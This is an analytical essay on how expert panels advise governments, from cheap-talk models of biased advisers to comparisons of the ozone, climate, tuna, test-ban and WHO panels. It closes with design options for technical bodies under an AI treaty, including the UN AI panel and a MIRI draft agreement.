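In a Council on Foreign Relations essay, Oweke counts four people among the UN panel's 40 members who work mainly for large American technology companies. He doubts that the panel can stay free of those companies' influence, since some of them have been accused of suppressing their own researchers' unfavourable findings. An employee who helps the panel report that safety depends on AI developers' goodwill may be criticising their own employer, and could lose a promotion or a job over it. The employee could also quietly influence a finding by asking for more evidence whenever a draft criticises the industry.

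The case for including company staff is that companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Someone who has trained a leading model knows which tests are easy to cheat and which safeguards fail in practice, and much of this is never published in journals. Excluding company staff would not remove the industry's influence either, because companies also fund a large share of academic research on AI. But employees usually owe their company confidentiality, so while they can draw on their experience to explain how such systems work, they probably can't reveal the unpublished test results that the panel most lacks.

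The published report gives some reason to think that the four did not silence the others. It is blunt about the power of AI companies and the safety thresholds they set for themselves without outside checks. But nobody outside the panel can tell what the members left out, or whether four people could have blocked a passage, since "broad consensus" is never defined.

The rules on conflicts of interest are less extensive than the ozone panel's. Candidates must disclose all conflicts when they are nominated, and members must continue to do so. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or "other source", which would include an employer. The resolution requires donations to the panel to be public, but it does not require anyone to publish the members' and candidates' declarations, and it has no rule on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. The list of members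 at the front of the report gives each person's country, which they do not represent, but not their employer.

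## How much to believe an adviser who has a stake

A researcher employed by an AI company may sit on the UN panel, and an engineer whose firm makes refrigerants may sit on the ozone panel. Each probably knows more about the subject than any diplomat, but also has a stake in what the diplomat does with the advice. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s using simple mathematical models, which leave out much about real experts but help explain which statements a sensible diplomat can still believe.

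### Why exact figures lose belief first

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. An adviser who knows the truth sends a message to a decision-maker who does not, and the decision-maker then acts. Economists call such a message "cheap talk", meaning that sending it carries no penalty and nobody can check it.

In the simplest version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It might be how strict a limit on a chemical should be, from 0 for no limit to 1 for a complete ban. The diplomat wants the result to match the truth. The adviser wants it to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, b, and the diplomat knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the result and the one it wanted, so one large miss adds more loss than several small ones of the same total size.

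Suppose the adviser wants the diplomat to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth (b = 0.1), and the diplomat believes whatever the adviser reports. If the truth is 0.5, the adviser will report 0.6. A diplomat who realizes this will subtract 0.1 from every report, so the adviser will add 0.2 instead, and the diplomat will have to subtract more. The diplomat therefore can't rely on any exact figure, because the adviser can always gain by exaggerating it a little.

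Vague statements can remain credible because the adviser can exaggerate them only by a large step. Suppose the adviser can say only "low" or "high", and the diplomat takes these to mean below and above 0.5. The diplomat will choose 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". But if the truth is 0.45, the adviser wants the diplomat to choose 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, and so says "high". The adviser does the same whenever the truth is above 0.4. Once the diplomat realises this, he or she takes "low" to mean below 0.4, and the best choices fall to 0.2 and 0.7. The adviser then starts saying "high" at 0.35.

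The dividing line between "low" and "high" stops moving at 0.3. The diplomat then chooses 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". If the truth is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants the diplomat to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. Below 0.3 the adviser prefers to say "low", and above it "high", so the diplomat can believe either answer. The average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 for a diplomat who has no advice and always picks 0.5.

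The diplomat can believe at most N different messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) restates that each message covers a range 4b wider than the one below it, and that the average squared error is 1/(12N²) + (N²−1)b²/3. These formulas give the following results.

| How much higher the adviser wants the result (b) | Believable messages | Dividing lines | Average squared error |
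|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

With only one message left, the adviser says the same thing whatever the truth is, and the diplomat learns nothing.

The dividing lines also show that advisers are most informative when they speak against their own interest. At b = 0.02, the lowest message narrows the truth to a range of 0.04, while the highest narrows it only to a range of 0.36. A chemical maker's engineer who says that a substitute works well deserves closer attention than one who says that it doesn't.

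When the diplomat knows the adviser's stake, the diplomat's decisions are still right on average, but they rest on less information. At b = 0.1, the diplomat picks 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average truth. The lost information also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is 0.041. That loss would be only 0.01 if the adviser could promise to tell the exact truth and the diplomat could rely on the promise. Even a biased adviser can therefore want someone to check their claims.

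*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such ranges exist. A more practical difficulty is that N is only a maximum. If the diplomat ignores the adviser, the adviser has no reason to choose words carefully, which makes ignoring the adviser sensible. Mistrust can therefore last even between people whose interests are quite close.

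The diplomat could also let the adviser decide. At b = 0.1, the adviser would always choose a result 0.1 too high. The squared error would be 0.01, a third of the error with advice alone. If the diplomat forbade any result above 0.9, the error would fall below 0.009. Even without that ceiling, handing over the decision is better than having no advice as long as b is below about 0.29. Governments dislike giving up decisions, but under the health regulations they let one official declare an emergency.

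### Opponents, checks and reputations

Whether a second adviser helps depends on which way the two advisers lean. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a decision-maker who hears two experts one after the other. Hearing both always helps if they lean in opposite directions. It is never better than hearing one if they lean the same way, because neither has a reason to expose the other's exaggeration. Even experts who lean in opposite directions do not reveal everything they know in a single round, though they can if they are allowed to reply to each other.

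At the 1959 test-ban talks in Geneva, experts from opposed governments rebutted each other extensively, yet the talks ended in separate statements. In the model, both experts know the truth and argue only about whether to reveal it, but in Geneva neither side knew how many earthquakes would look like a small explosion, so each could defend a convenient estimate without lying.

Experts who share a bias can still be led to report truthfully if they hold the same information and the decision-maker can compare their reports. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021), a decision-maker who sees two reports conflict can respond with a choice that both experts dislike, so neither gains by misreporting. But if the experts also choose what to investigate, they can report honestly on every study they commission and still mislead governments by avoiding studies that might produce unwelcome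 results.

The problem changes much more when claims can be checked. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik distinguishes cheap talk from older work in which experts can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose several companies want regulators to think their products are safe, and everybody knows that each has test results it could prove. The company with the best results will publish them. Regulators then think less of the companies that stay silent, so the one with the next best results publishes too. This continues until regulators assume that any company still silent has the worst results.

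This works only if the regulators know that the results exist. A company that might not have run the test can stay silent without revealing that its results were bad. Publication also has to be easy and inexpensive. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing checkable information takes money or effort, an extra adviser can leave the decision-maker worse off, because each adviser discloses less when others may disclose instead. For the test-ban experts, joint trials made many claims checkable.

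Reputation can help when nobody can check a claim immediately, because an adviser who expects to be consulted again has something to lose by exaggerating. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) models an adviser and a decision-maker who deal with each other repeatedly, where the decision-maker can use only threats that the two would not later agree to drop. The decision-maker's best result gets worse as the adviser's bias grows, but it stays better than having no advice even when the bias is enormous, whereas a single meeting with such an adviser would be useless.

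Experts also have reputations to protect. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2018) find that even good experts avoid admitting what they don't know if they want to look competent. Where a question may have no answer, they show that checking whether it could be answered works better than checking later whether the experts' predictions came true, because a good expert will have recognised that nobody could answer it. For instance, a diplomat could ask outside specialists whether existing data can support any forecast of AI's effect on jobs, rather than wait ten years to see which forecast was right. Outsiders can check the UN panel's list of seven areas without firm conclusions in the same way, though concern for reputation tends to discourage experts from making such admissions.

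The arithmetic so far assumes that the diplomat knows the size of the stake. If an adviser hides it, the diplomat will discount too little and the adviser can push the decision upwards. Declarations of interest reduce this danger. But in an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, disclosing an expert's incentives could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice.

An adviser's stake can also change from one month to the next. Jain and Roy describe a factory manager who always wants more capacity than headquarters does, and wants it most when demand looks strong. In their main example, she can make five believable distinctions about local conditions after bad news about demand, but none after good news. Similarly, users of a chemical under the ozone treaty had less reason to be frank once they could hope for an exemption. A declaration that lists an expert's employer does not show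 which situation the expert is in.

### When a government believes an international organisation

International organisations have a stake in the advice they give, because they usually want governments to act and don't pay for the action. When an organisation warns of a crisis, the warning fits its known bias, and the cheap-talk model gives least reason to believe advice of that kind. Fang and Stone (2012) ask in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors* how such a warning can persuade anyone.

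In their model, the organisation has imperfect information about whether there is a crisis and sends a public message. The government then either sets policy itself or lets a domestic expert decide. The expert has better information than the organisation. All three want the policy to fit the facts, but only the government bears the burden of changing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the organisation reads the situation correctly 70% of the time and the domestic expert 90%. If the organisation sees no sign of a crisis, leaving policy alone will be right 70% of the time, but the expert would be right 90%. The organisation therefore always wants the expert in charge, and would sound the alarm even when it saw no sign of trouble. The government realises this, so it ignores the alarm.

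Suppose there is an even chance that the domestic expert is an activist who will demand action regardless of the evidence. On a quiet day, the activist would be right only 30% of the time. Handing the decision to the expert would then be right 60% of the time on average, which is worse than leaving policy alone. The organisation stays silent on quiet days, so its alarm is informative. After an alarm, the expert would be right 80% of the time and inaction only 30%, so the government hands over the decision unless action is very expensive. With these numbers, the organisation becomes credible once the chance of an activist exceeds one in three.

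The opposite bias does not help either. If the domestic expert may be an official who always prefers to do nothing, the organisation loses nothing by putting that person in charge, so it again has a reason to sound the alarm every time.

Fang and Stone conclude that a government most readily believes an international organisation when some people at home would go further than the organisation does, whereas the usual view is that these organisations have most influence where domestic groups share their aims. They illustrate this with China, where the Politburo held its first study session on climate change after the IPCC's 2007 report, and where a renewable-energy engineer became science minister that April. The timing fits, but governments choose ministers for many reasons, so the appointment is weak evidence that the report persuaded anyone. A technical committee also addresses many governments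 at once, and if Fang and Stone are right, some could believe a warning that others disregard.

### More experts and the same data

Most committees have more than one or two experts, and the additional experts can make the advice much more accurate. If fifteen experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 95% of the time.

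The gain depends on the experts judging independently. If all fifteen rely on the same data and interpret them in the same way, they will be right or wrong together, so the majority will be right only 70% of the time. More realistically, suppose there is a 20% chance that the data mislead everyone, and that otherwise the experts judge independently and are each right 87.5% of the time. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time. Adding another hundred experts would barely change that, because the same data would mislead them too.

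In 1958 the experts in Geneva based their estimate for underground explosions on a single test, so their agreement added little to the evidence from that test. Better data would have helped more than adding another delegation.

A larger committee is more likely to be wrong when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the fifteen is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 21% of the time. Experts may also share a mistake because of how they chose their field. *The Quality of Expertise* argues that people research a question because they expect it to be fruitful, so those who choose a field tend to be too optimistic about the quality of their own work in it. Averaging the opinions of a committee made up entirely of such people cannot remove this error.

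### The least worried member decides

A consensus rule can hold a panel's published figure down to its lowest estimate. Suppose five members estimate the risk of an accident at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30%, and each blocks any figure above their own. The panel can publish only 2%, and readers of the report don't see that the middle estimate was 10% and the average 13.4%.

The published figure also falls as the panel grows. If members' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 30%, the lowest of five will be about 5% on average. The lowest of forty, the size of the UN panel, will be about 0.7%. The larger panel therefore publishes a less worrying number, even though it may know more. If each member instead blocked any figure below their own, the only figure the five could publish would be 30%.

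A member with a stake has much more power under consensus than under majority rule. If the member whose estimate is 2% claims to believe the risk is zero, the published figure drops to zero, while the middle estimate stays at 10%. One company employee could do this without persuading any colleague.

A diplomat who knows how the panel reached its figure can allow for this. Ressa described the UN panel's report as a floor, which suggests reading its warnings as a minimum. But a floor of 2% could come from five people who all believe 2%, or from the five in the example, and the two cases call for different precautions. Members also change their minds during discussion, so a real consensus may be less lopsided than one in which everybody keeps their first estimate.

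A yes-or-no answer is less open to exaggeration than a number. Kawamura finds that binary messages work well when exaggeration is the main source of distortion. This finding partly supports the yes-or-no form of WHO's emergency declaration, which some committee members disliked. An intermediate level of alert would give governments more information only if they believed that experts chose it based on the evidence.

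### Honest experts and governments that have already decided

Many advisers are probably more honest than those in the models. Scientists have professional norms, and most people dislike lying even if nobody finds out. Most participants in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment showed a limited aversion to lying. Le Quement starts from the view that many experts are committed to unbiased advice, so someone who asks several in turn has a fair chance of meeting an honest one. But it is hard to tell which one is honest when their answers differ.

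An expert who works in industry may want to protect their employer, impress other scientists and prevent an accident, all at the same time. No single value of b describes such a person, so the formulas are more useful for comparing situations than for working out how much to discount a particular expert's advice.

The models may also be too favourable to diplomats, who in all of them want to know the truth before they choose. Research on international organisations has often made a similar assumption, that knowledge comes first and policy follows from it. As Littoz-Monnet recounts, Ernst Haas argued that groups of like-minded professionals could sometimes influence international organisations, although the organisations mostly acted out of habit. Work in the 1990s examined how "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share an understanding of what causes a problem, shape policy.

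A government that has already made a decision may want an expert report so that it can justify the decision to voters, courts or other governments, and blame the experts if it goes wrong. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments cited WHO's declaration in their emergency decrees. Some were surely acting on the warning, and others may have wanted legal support for measures they had already planned, but the citation looks the same in both cases.

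We can learn more about why a government wants advice from whom it asks and when. A government that wants to learn something gains from hearing experts with opposed interests before it decides, while one that wants political cover will prefer an adviser who already agrees with it and may not ask until after it has decided.

A biased adviser may have to be vague to be believed at all, but a government looking for political cover can read its own preference into vague advice. The tuna commission's negotiators may have done this with the 2028 recovery date for bigeye. They may instead have misunderstood the advice, but the wording allowed the misreading either way.

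## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A committee's rules affect what governments can do with its advice, whether they want to learn from it or only want something to quote. The seven cases differ in nearly all of those rules. For AI, the table covers only the UN panel.

| Case | Who sits | Who appoints | Question | Who may edit | If governments disagree | Time to answer | What the decision body did |
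|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desertification and biodiversity | Government delegates | Each government | Broad: how to protect land and nature | The delegates | Nothing changes | About two years | In 2026, invited parties to consider the land findings if they wished |
| Ozone technology panel | Specialists, some from industry | The parties; co-chairs choose most committee members | Narrow: which substitutes work, and at what cost | Only the experts | Existing limits stay, but two-thirds can vote to tighten them | About a year | Mostly followed the advice, but later added exemptions |
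| Atlantic tuna | Government and other scientists | Mainly governments | Narrow: how much boats can catch | Only the scientists | No new measure | In time for the yearly meeting | Matched the advice exactly 39% of the time; followed the bluefin formula in 2025 |
| Climate panel | Volunteer scientists | Elected officers, mainly from governments' lists | Broad: causes, effects and remedies | Governments, line by line, in the summary | Disputed text drops out | About six years | Drew on the findings in major climate agreements |
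| Nuclear test ban | Scientists from rival states | Each government | Narrow: can a network detect tests? | The scientists, by agreement | No treaty | Seven weeks in 1958; twenty years from 1976 | The US disputed the 1958 estimate; the 1996 treaty used the later design |
| Health emergencies | Experts from a roster | WHO's Director-General | Yes or no: is this an emergency? | The Director-General issues the recommendations | He decides alone | Hours or days | He declared emergencies; several governments rejected the travel advice in 2026 |
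| UN panel on AI | 40 experts | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Very broad: benefits, risks and other effects | Only the experts | Governments have no text to decide on | Four months | Discussed the first report and adopted nothing |

No single column separates the advice that governments followed from the advice they ignored. Seven cases are also a small sample. In *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics*, the political scientist Peter Haas (2018) counts more than 32 international science advisory panels, and 140 global environmental assessments since 1977. The cases can show that governments sometimes follow advice that lacks a supposed condition for success, or ignore advice that meets it, but they can't show how often the condition helps.

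### Five conditions and their exceptions

Five conditions seem likely to make governments follow expert advice: the experts are independent of governments, the question is narrow and technical, governments help write the text, each side can check the evidence, and governments can bear the consequences of the decision.

The ozone panel supports the case for independence, since governments can't instruct its members or change its reports, and they have mostly acted on those reports. But governments, including Cold War rivals, chose the members of the test-ban Group of Scientific Experts, and the Group's design still went into the treaty.

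Independence may also be more a result of political agreement than a cause of it. Andresen and colleagues observe that governments gave more autonomy to the scientific bodies on ozone, where they had less to disagree about, and kept some control over the climate panel. In that case, independent panels would tend to have good records even if their independence contributed nothing.

Saunders, Gilek and Linke's *Knowledge for environmental governance*, a study of fisheries and nutrient pollution in the Baltic Sea, contrasts the view that science should be as apolitical as possible with the view that advisers should accept that science and politics are entangled, and make use of it. Andresen and colleagues think scientists need autonomy while they produce findings, and governments need to be involved when the findings become advice. They add that rich countries value autonomy highly, while poorer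 countries often see "autonomous" science as work that rich countries do for themselves. Independence can therefore make a panel more credible to some governments and less legitimate to others.

Expert committees give better answers to narrow questions. The test-ban Group could settle most disagreements about its network with a trial, while the ozone panel struggled once it had to decide what was "economically feasible" for strawberry growers. But although the tuna scientists also had a narrow question, governments usually departed from their answer or did nothing. When the answer is a figure in tonnes, each minister can see exactly what the national fleet will lose.

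Land degradation neutrality is the case that best supports giving governments part-ownership of the text, although scientists wrote that framework. The biodiversity assessments are the exception, because governments reopened the argument after approving the summaries. Andresen and colleagues report that most analysts think the climate panel's intergovernmental character has made it more influential. That may be right, but there is no close comparison, because no climate panel of similar size and scope has worked without government approval. The ozone panel had plenty of influence without letting governments edit anything, so it may be enough for governments to have a say in the question put to the experts and in the final decision.

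Evidence that all parties could check helped the test-ban experts, who quarrelled over American data in 1959 but later ran joint trials. Tuna is again the exception, because governments set quotas far above the committee's advice before 2009 even though their own scientists sat on it and could examine the stock estimates. Shared data can settle a dispute about the number of fish, but not about which countries should catch fewer.

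Cost explains more of the cases than the other four conditions do. European fishing quotas exceeded the advice most for the countries facing the deepest cuts. The ozone treaty kept costs down for its poorer members. The tuna commission cut the eastern bluefin quota by 39% for 2010, even though this was expensive for the fleets. Refusing the cut had also become expensive, because governments were facing a possible trade ban.

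The whaling case is harder to explain by cost. In 1982 the whaling commission banned all commercial whaling, although its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. The anti-whaling majority would have lost little money by following the advice, but it objected to whaling on moral grounds, regardless of how many whales there were.

This argument risks being circular, because it is easy to call a cost bearable after governments have borne it. The European figures avoid this, since the advised cut is known before ministers meet.

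### What other comparisons found

Haas (1992) draws together seven case studies in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert networks. Haas calls such a network an "epistemic community" if its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. The five groups that worked on trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling, ozone and food aid met this definition. The other two, banking regulators and the economists who helped plan the post-war economic order, came close.

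The researchers identified each group's members and beliefs, and traced the members' actions. They compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and between countries where the experts were and were not active. In several cases the experts shaped how governments first understood the issue and which policies they considered. But how far states adopted the experts' preferences depended heavily on the distribution of power. In the study of post-war economic planning, experts could agree only on matters far removed from the main political disputes.

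Adler (1992) found that arms-control experts were really several factions with some common ground, yet their ideas became the starting point for the treaty limiting missile defences. Experts can therefore be useful without agreeing about everything. In Geneva in 1958, American scientists who disagreed about a test ban could likewise agree on a monitoring network.

The journal issue explains how expert networks gain influence better than it shows how often they do, and later work did little to fill that gap. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, writes that most of the research focused narrowly on scientists and single cases.

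In a 2000 book, Andresen and others compared five environmental regimes (whaling, climate, ozone, the North Sea and acid rain in Europe) to see how far governments followed scientific advice and how much the link between scientists and officials mattered. Andresen and colleagues added biodiversity in a 2018 update and found that ozone was the only global regime in which decisions followed the advice.

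The two regional regimes, on acid rain and North Sea pollution, became more effective as scientists came to agree. Britain had at first argued that the evidence on both problems was too inconclusive to justify action. It also helped that each regime involved fewer and more similar countries than a global treaty does.

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces nine case studies, ranging from international talks on climate change to rainfall forecasts for farmers in Zimbabwe. The team drew general propositions from the cases and offered them as ideas for others to test. Midway through, the researchers shifted their attention from the published reports to the long process of contact between scientists and users, which seemed to matter more. They concluded that the same assessment can influence one audience and not another, depending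 on whether each finds it credible, relevant and legitimate. Cash and Clark had already proposed those three terms in 2002, so the book isn't an independent test of them.

Two of the nine studies differ on how much the design of an assessment affects its influence. One finds that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the region's politics changed, while the assessments themselves changed little. The other finds that Polish and Bulgarian officials and other groups responded differently to assessments for the European Union and the World Bank, and attributes this to how the assessors worked, from collecting data to writing the final report.

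All three comparisons found that influence depends on much more than the quality of the science, which is consistent with the tuna and whaling cases. The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because they cover some of the same issues. Haas's contributors and Andresen's both studied ozone and whaling, and Andresen's book and the one by Clark and colleagues both cover climate.

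### Did the successful committees have easy problems?

Andresen and colleagues call a problem "benign" when governments have little to fight about and "malign" when they have a lot. A benign problem could produce both a well-designed committee and governments that follow its advice, even if the design had no effect. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* makes this point about treaties in general, and recommends comparing many agreements to separate the effects of the problem from those of the design. Miles (2002), in *Environmental regime effectiveness confronting theory with evidence*, covers fourteen regimes, using case histories and statistics. Andresen worked on that book, and he and his 2018 co-authors cite it to support their view that the political nature of a problem matters most.

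The doubt is serious, but the ozone problem looks easy in retrospect partly because governments made it easier. Developing countries got a ten-year grace period and help from the Multilateral Fund. Only a few interested states took part in the panels at first, and those that joined later tended to accept what the early members had agreed. The technology panel also helped by showing which substitutes worked.

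A fairer test of design is to look at one problem before and after the design changed.

The parties to the desertification convention replaced advisers chosen mainly by region with the Science-Policy Interface in 2013. Outside reviewers now check its reports, but the count of its contributions to conference decisions starts only in 2015, so it can't show how much the reform achieved. Other things also changed, including a new UN land target and help for countries to report on it. The conference kept its consensus rule, and in 2026 one government could still delay the findings. The reform probably improved the advice, but there is much less evidence that it changed what governments did.

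A better comparison is between two periods when governments wanted to raise the bluefin quota. In the years after 2014 they negotiated each increase and went above the maximum their scientists had advised. In 2025 they adopted the total that a formula produced. This is some evidence that the formula restrained them. But the 2025 total was about twice the 2017 quota, so restraint was easier. The formula also can't explain the deepest cut, because governments made that cut more than a decade before they adopted the formula.

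The test-ban Group had other advantages over the experts of 1958 besides its design, including better computers and, from 1985, a Soviet leader who wanted to cooperate. The thaw can't explain all the technical progress, because the Group had proposed the basic design of its monitoring system by 1978 and held its first trial in 1984. It probably does explain much of the timing of the treaty, which governments began to negotiate only in 1994. By then, the Group's work had given them a tested monitoring system.

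At the whaling commission, the governments changed more than the committee did. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes how the commission began as a "whaling club" while the large whales declined. Better scientific advice was an important reason for its later move towards conservation. Then the environmental movement came to dominate the commission, and governments paid little attention to the scientists. Andresen and colleagues attribute the committee's loss of influence to a conflict over values.

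### Three ways advice can fail

Advice may be wrong, good advice may go unheard, or governments may hear good advice and reject it. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Wrong advice comes from poor data, weak review or the experts' own interests. The climate panel's 2007 report predicted that all Himalayan glaciers would disappear within 25 years, a mistake that reviewers missed in two rounds. The panel later changed its procedures and set up a task force to restore its credibility. In the test-ban talks, an inflated estimate of how many earthquakes resemble explosions was harder to correct, because the experts had no agreed way to revise it. More data, outside reviewers and a set date for revision are sensible remedies.

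Good advice goes unheard when it arrives late, answers a question nobody asked or is hard to act on. On 23 January 2020, WHO told countries to prepare but also said there was no international emergency, and better data would not have made that message clearer. Clark and colleagues note that decision-makers and scientists both often misjudge which policy questions science can help to answer. They can find out which ones by talking before the work begins, while the scientists can still change the question. Advice also needs a protected place on the agenda to be heard, as the desertification talks showed.

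When governments refuse expert advice, the cause is their interests or values. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention agree that chrysotile asbestos meets every criterion for listing, yet a few governments keep it off the list. Another study would not persuade them, and would give them a reason to wait for its results. Money for those who would lose, a penalty for refusal or a different default rule can change governments' positions. It may also help if governments agree on a rule before they know who will lose.

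A refusal to follow advice is hard to recognise because a government can present it as doubt about the science, as Britain may have done over acid rain. One check is how the same government treats similar advice that suits it. Between 1984 and 1992, European ministers closely followed scientific advice on fish catches only when it called for small changes. Distrust of the scientists alone would have given them as much reason to ignore advice that called for small changes.

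Governments aren't always wrong to reject expert advice. Andresen and colleagues describe scientific evidence as one of several things policymakers can legitimately consider, and a government may reasonably accept a risk that its advisers would not. Advisers can also make rejection more likely by claiming too much, as WHO did about travel restrictions in May 2026. More careful wording might have persuaded some governments, but it would not have persuaded the United States, which had already decided on a ban that took effect the next day.

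## Design options for technical panels under an AI agreement

Governments that sign an AI agreement might limit how much computing power goes into training a model, or require tests before a company releases one. They would need experts to tell them where to set the limit and whether anyone has crossed it. Older treaties offer several designs for a panel of such experts, but none of the panels in the seven cases dealt with a subject that changed as quickly as AI.

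### How fast the advice goes out of date

METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete 50% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates show slower growth. Britain's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months in May 2026, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put it at roughly four months in June.

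The table shows how much longer the tasks would become between one report and the next.

| Doubling time | After 30 days | After 6 months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.3 times | 4 times | 17 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

If the four-month estimate is right, models can do tasks eight times as long by the time a yearly panel reports again. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the length more than triples.

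METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that point by May 2026. The 89-day figure also predates a correction in March that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Task length does not measure danger either, since a model that can finish a task eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as likely to help somebody build a weapon. The table is therefore more useful for deciding how often a panel should report than for predicting what it will find.

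A panel would also depend on companies for much of its evidence. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that competition and legal worries affect which data companies share. The field moves so fast that researchers often publish important work without peer review, so a panel has to check the quality of its sources itself.

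### Two plans for the UN

Pouget and colleagues drew on a workshop held in July 2024, while governments were still negotiating whether to create a UN panel. They concluded that no single body could be quick, be rigorous and win the support of every government. A report on the dangers of the most advanced systems would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. A broader report would give governments more to disagree about. Letting governments help write the report might win their support but would slow the work.

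Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments approving the summary much as they do in the climate panel. Independent scientists would write a narrower one each year on the risks of advanced AI. They suggested three possible hosts for the yearly report, each with a weakness. The national AI safety institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD leaves out most countries, and the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, has less secure funding.

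Governments chose almost the opposite design for the UN panel, which reports every year without governments approving the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific UN process might water down the discussion of risks and still fail to win governments over. The panel's blunt first report does not support the concern about risks. It is too early to tell whether the panel will win governments over, because they have not yet had a text to adopt.

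A government can quote either the UN panel's report or the International AI Safety Report, whichever suits it. Pouget and colleagues suggest shared advisers, joint events and formal agreements between the two bodies to keep them consistent. But shared advisers also make the reports less independent of each other, and the two bodies already have the same chair. It might be more useful for each to publish a short list of its disagreements with the other and the reasons for them.

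In April 2025, Morse, Trager and Lall responded to an early draft of the UN resolution with *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which proposed a single organisation for both political approval and expert assessment. A council of 40 states would approve the experts and the yearly report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write that report and oversee four working groups, each of the same size. The groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals. Each group would publish a report and then an update six months later, so governments would not have to wait a year for new evidence.

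The main committee would exclude anyone who currently works for a company or a government, or who earns significant consulting fees from one. Former employees could join. Each working group could include up to three people with ties to industry, for a total of at most 12. An advisory council of companies would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on its draft. Company staff could therefore explain how their systems work without writing the main report. The committee would adopt its report by consensus but include every credible position, which would make it harder for the least worried member to keep a published estimate low.

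Under this plan the experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes. In the climate panel, by contrast, one determined government can hold up a sentence. A state that lost the vote could add a footnote saying it disagreed.

The council would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the whole report, which weakens the plan. Fourteen states could not rewrite a sentence they disliked, but they could block approval until the experts removed the sentence. The council could prevent this by agreeing that the experts may publish their own text if the council has not approved the report within, say, 60 days.

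A more basic objection is that 27 governments could still vote to change a correct finding. Morse and colleagues accept this risk because they expect governments to take more notice of a report they have approved. The climate and biodiversity panels provide little evidence for that expectation. If governments get this power, the report should at least print the experts' original sentence next to the amended one. The UN resolution created no council of states, so the idea remains untested for AI. Robert Trager worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent arguments for involving governments.

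### A technical body that can act for thirty days

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expects that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. Its researchers have drafted a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the treaty's technical body much more power than either of the UN plans does.

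The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. It forbids training a new model with more than 10²⁴ of them and requires approval for any run above 10²². These limits are strict enough that a company could not lawfully train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The technical body sits below the council, and its head, the Director-General, can change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The Director-General can also change the size of the chip clusters that inspectors must monitor and the boundaries of the research that the agreement restricts. These changes last thirty days unless the council approves them, and each council member has a veto.

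Suppose on 1 March somebody discovers a training method that needs only a third of the usual computing power. The Director-General lowers the limit that day from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³. A company that was about to start a run of 5 × 10²³ has to wait. During March the technical staff explain their evidence to both governments. At the end of the month one government approves the lower limit, but the company's home government refuses. The limit returns to 10²⁴, and the run is again below it.

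But the company still can't start. Under another article, every run above 10²² needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either can refuse. The government that wanted the lower limit can therefore tell its inspector not to sign. The other government can retaliate by blocking runs in its rival's country, and soon neither country may be able to train anything of that size. MIRI could accept this outcome because it wants a halt, but it would be much harder to accept for governments that wanted AI development to continue under supervision.

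Research has no such second safeguard. If the Director-General restricts work on the new method and one government refuses to extend the restriction, scientists can publish the method on the thirty-first day, and no later agreement can undo that. A thirty-day limit therefore protects less well against dangerous knowledge than against a large training run, which inspectors can still stop.

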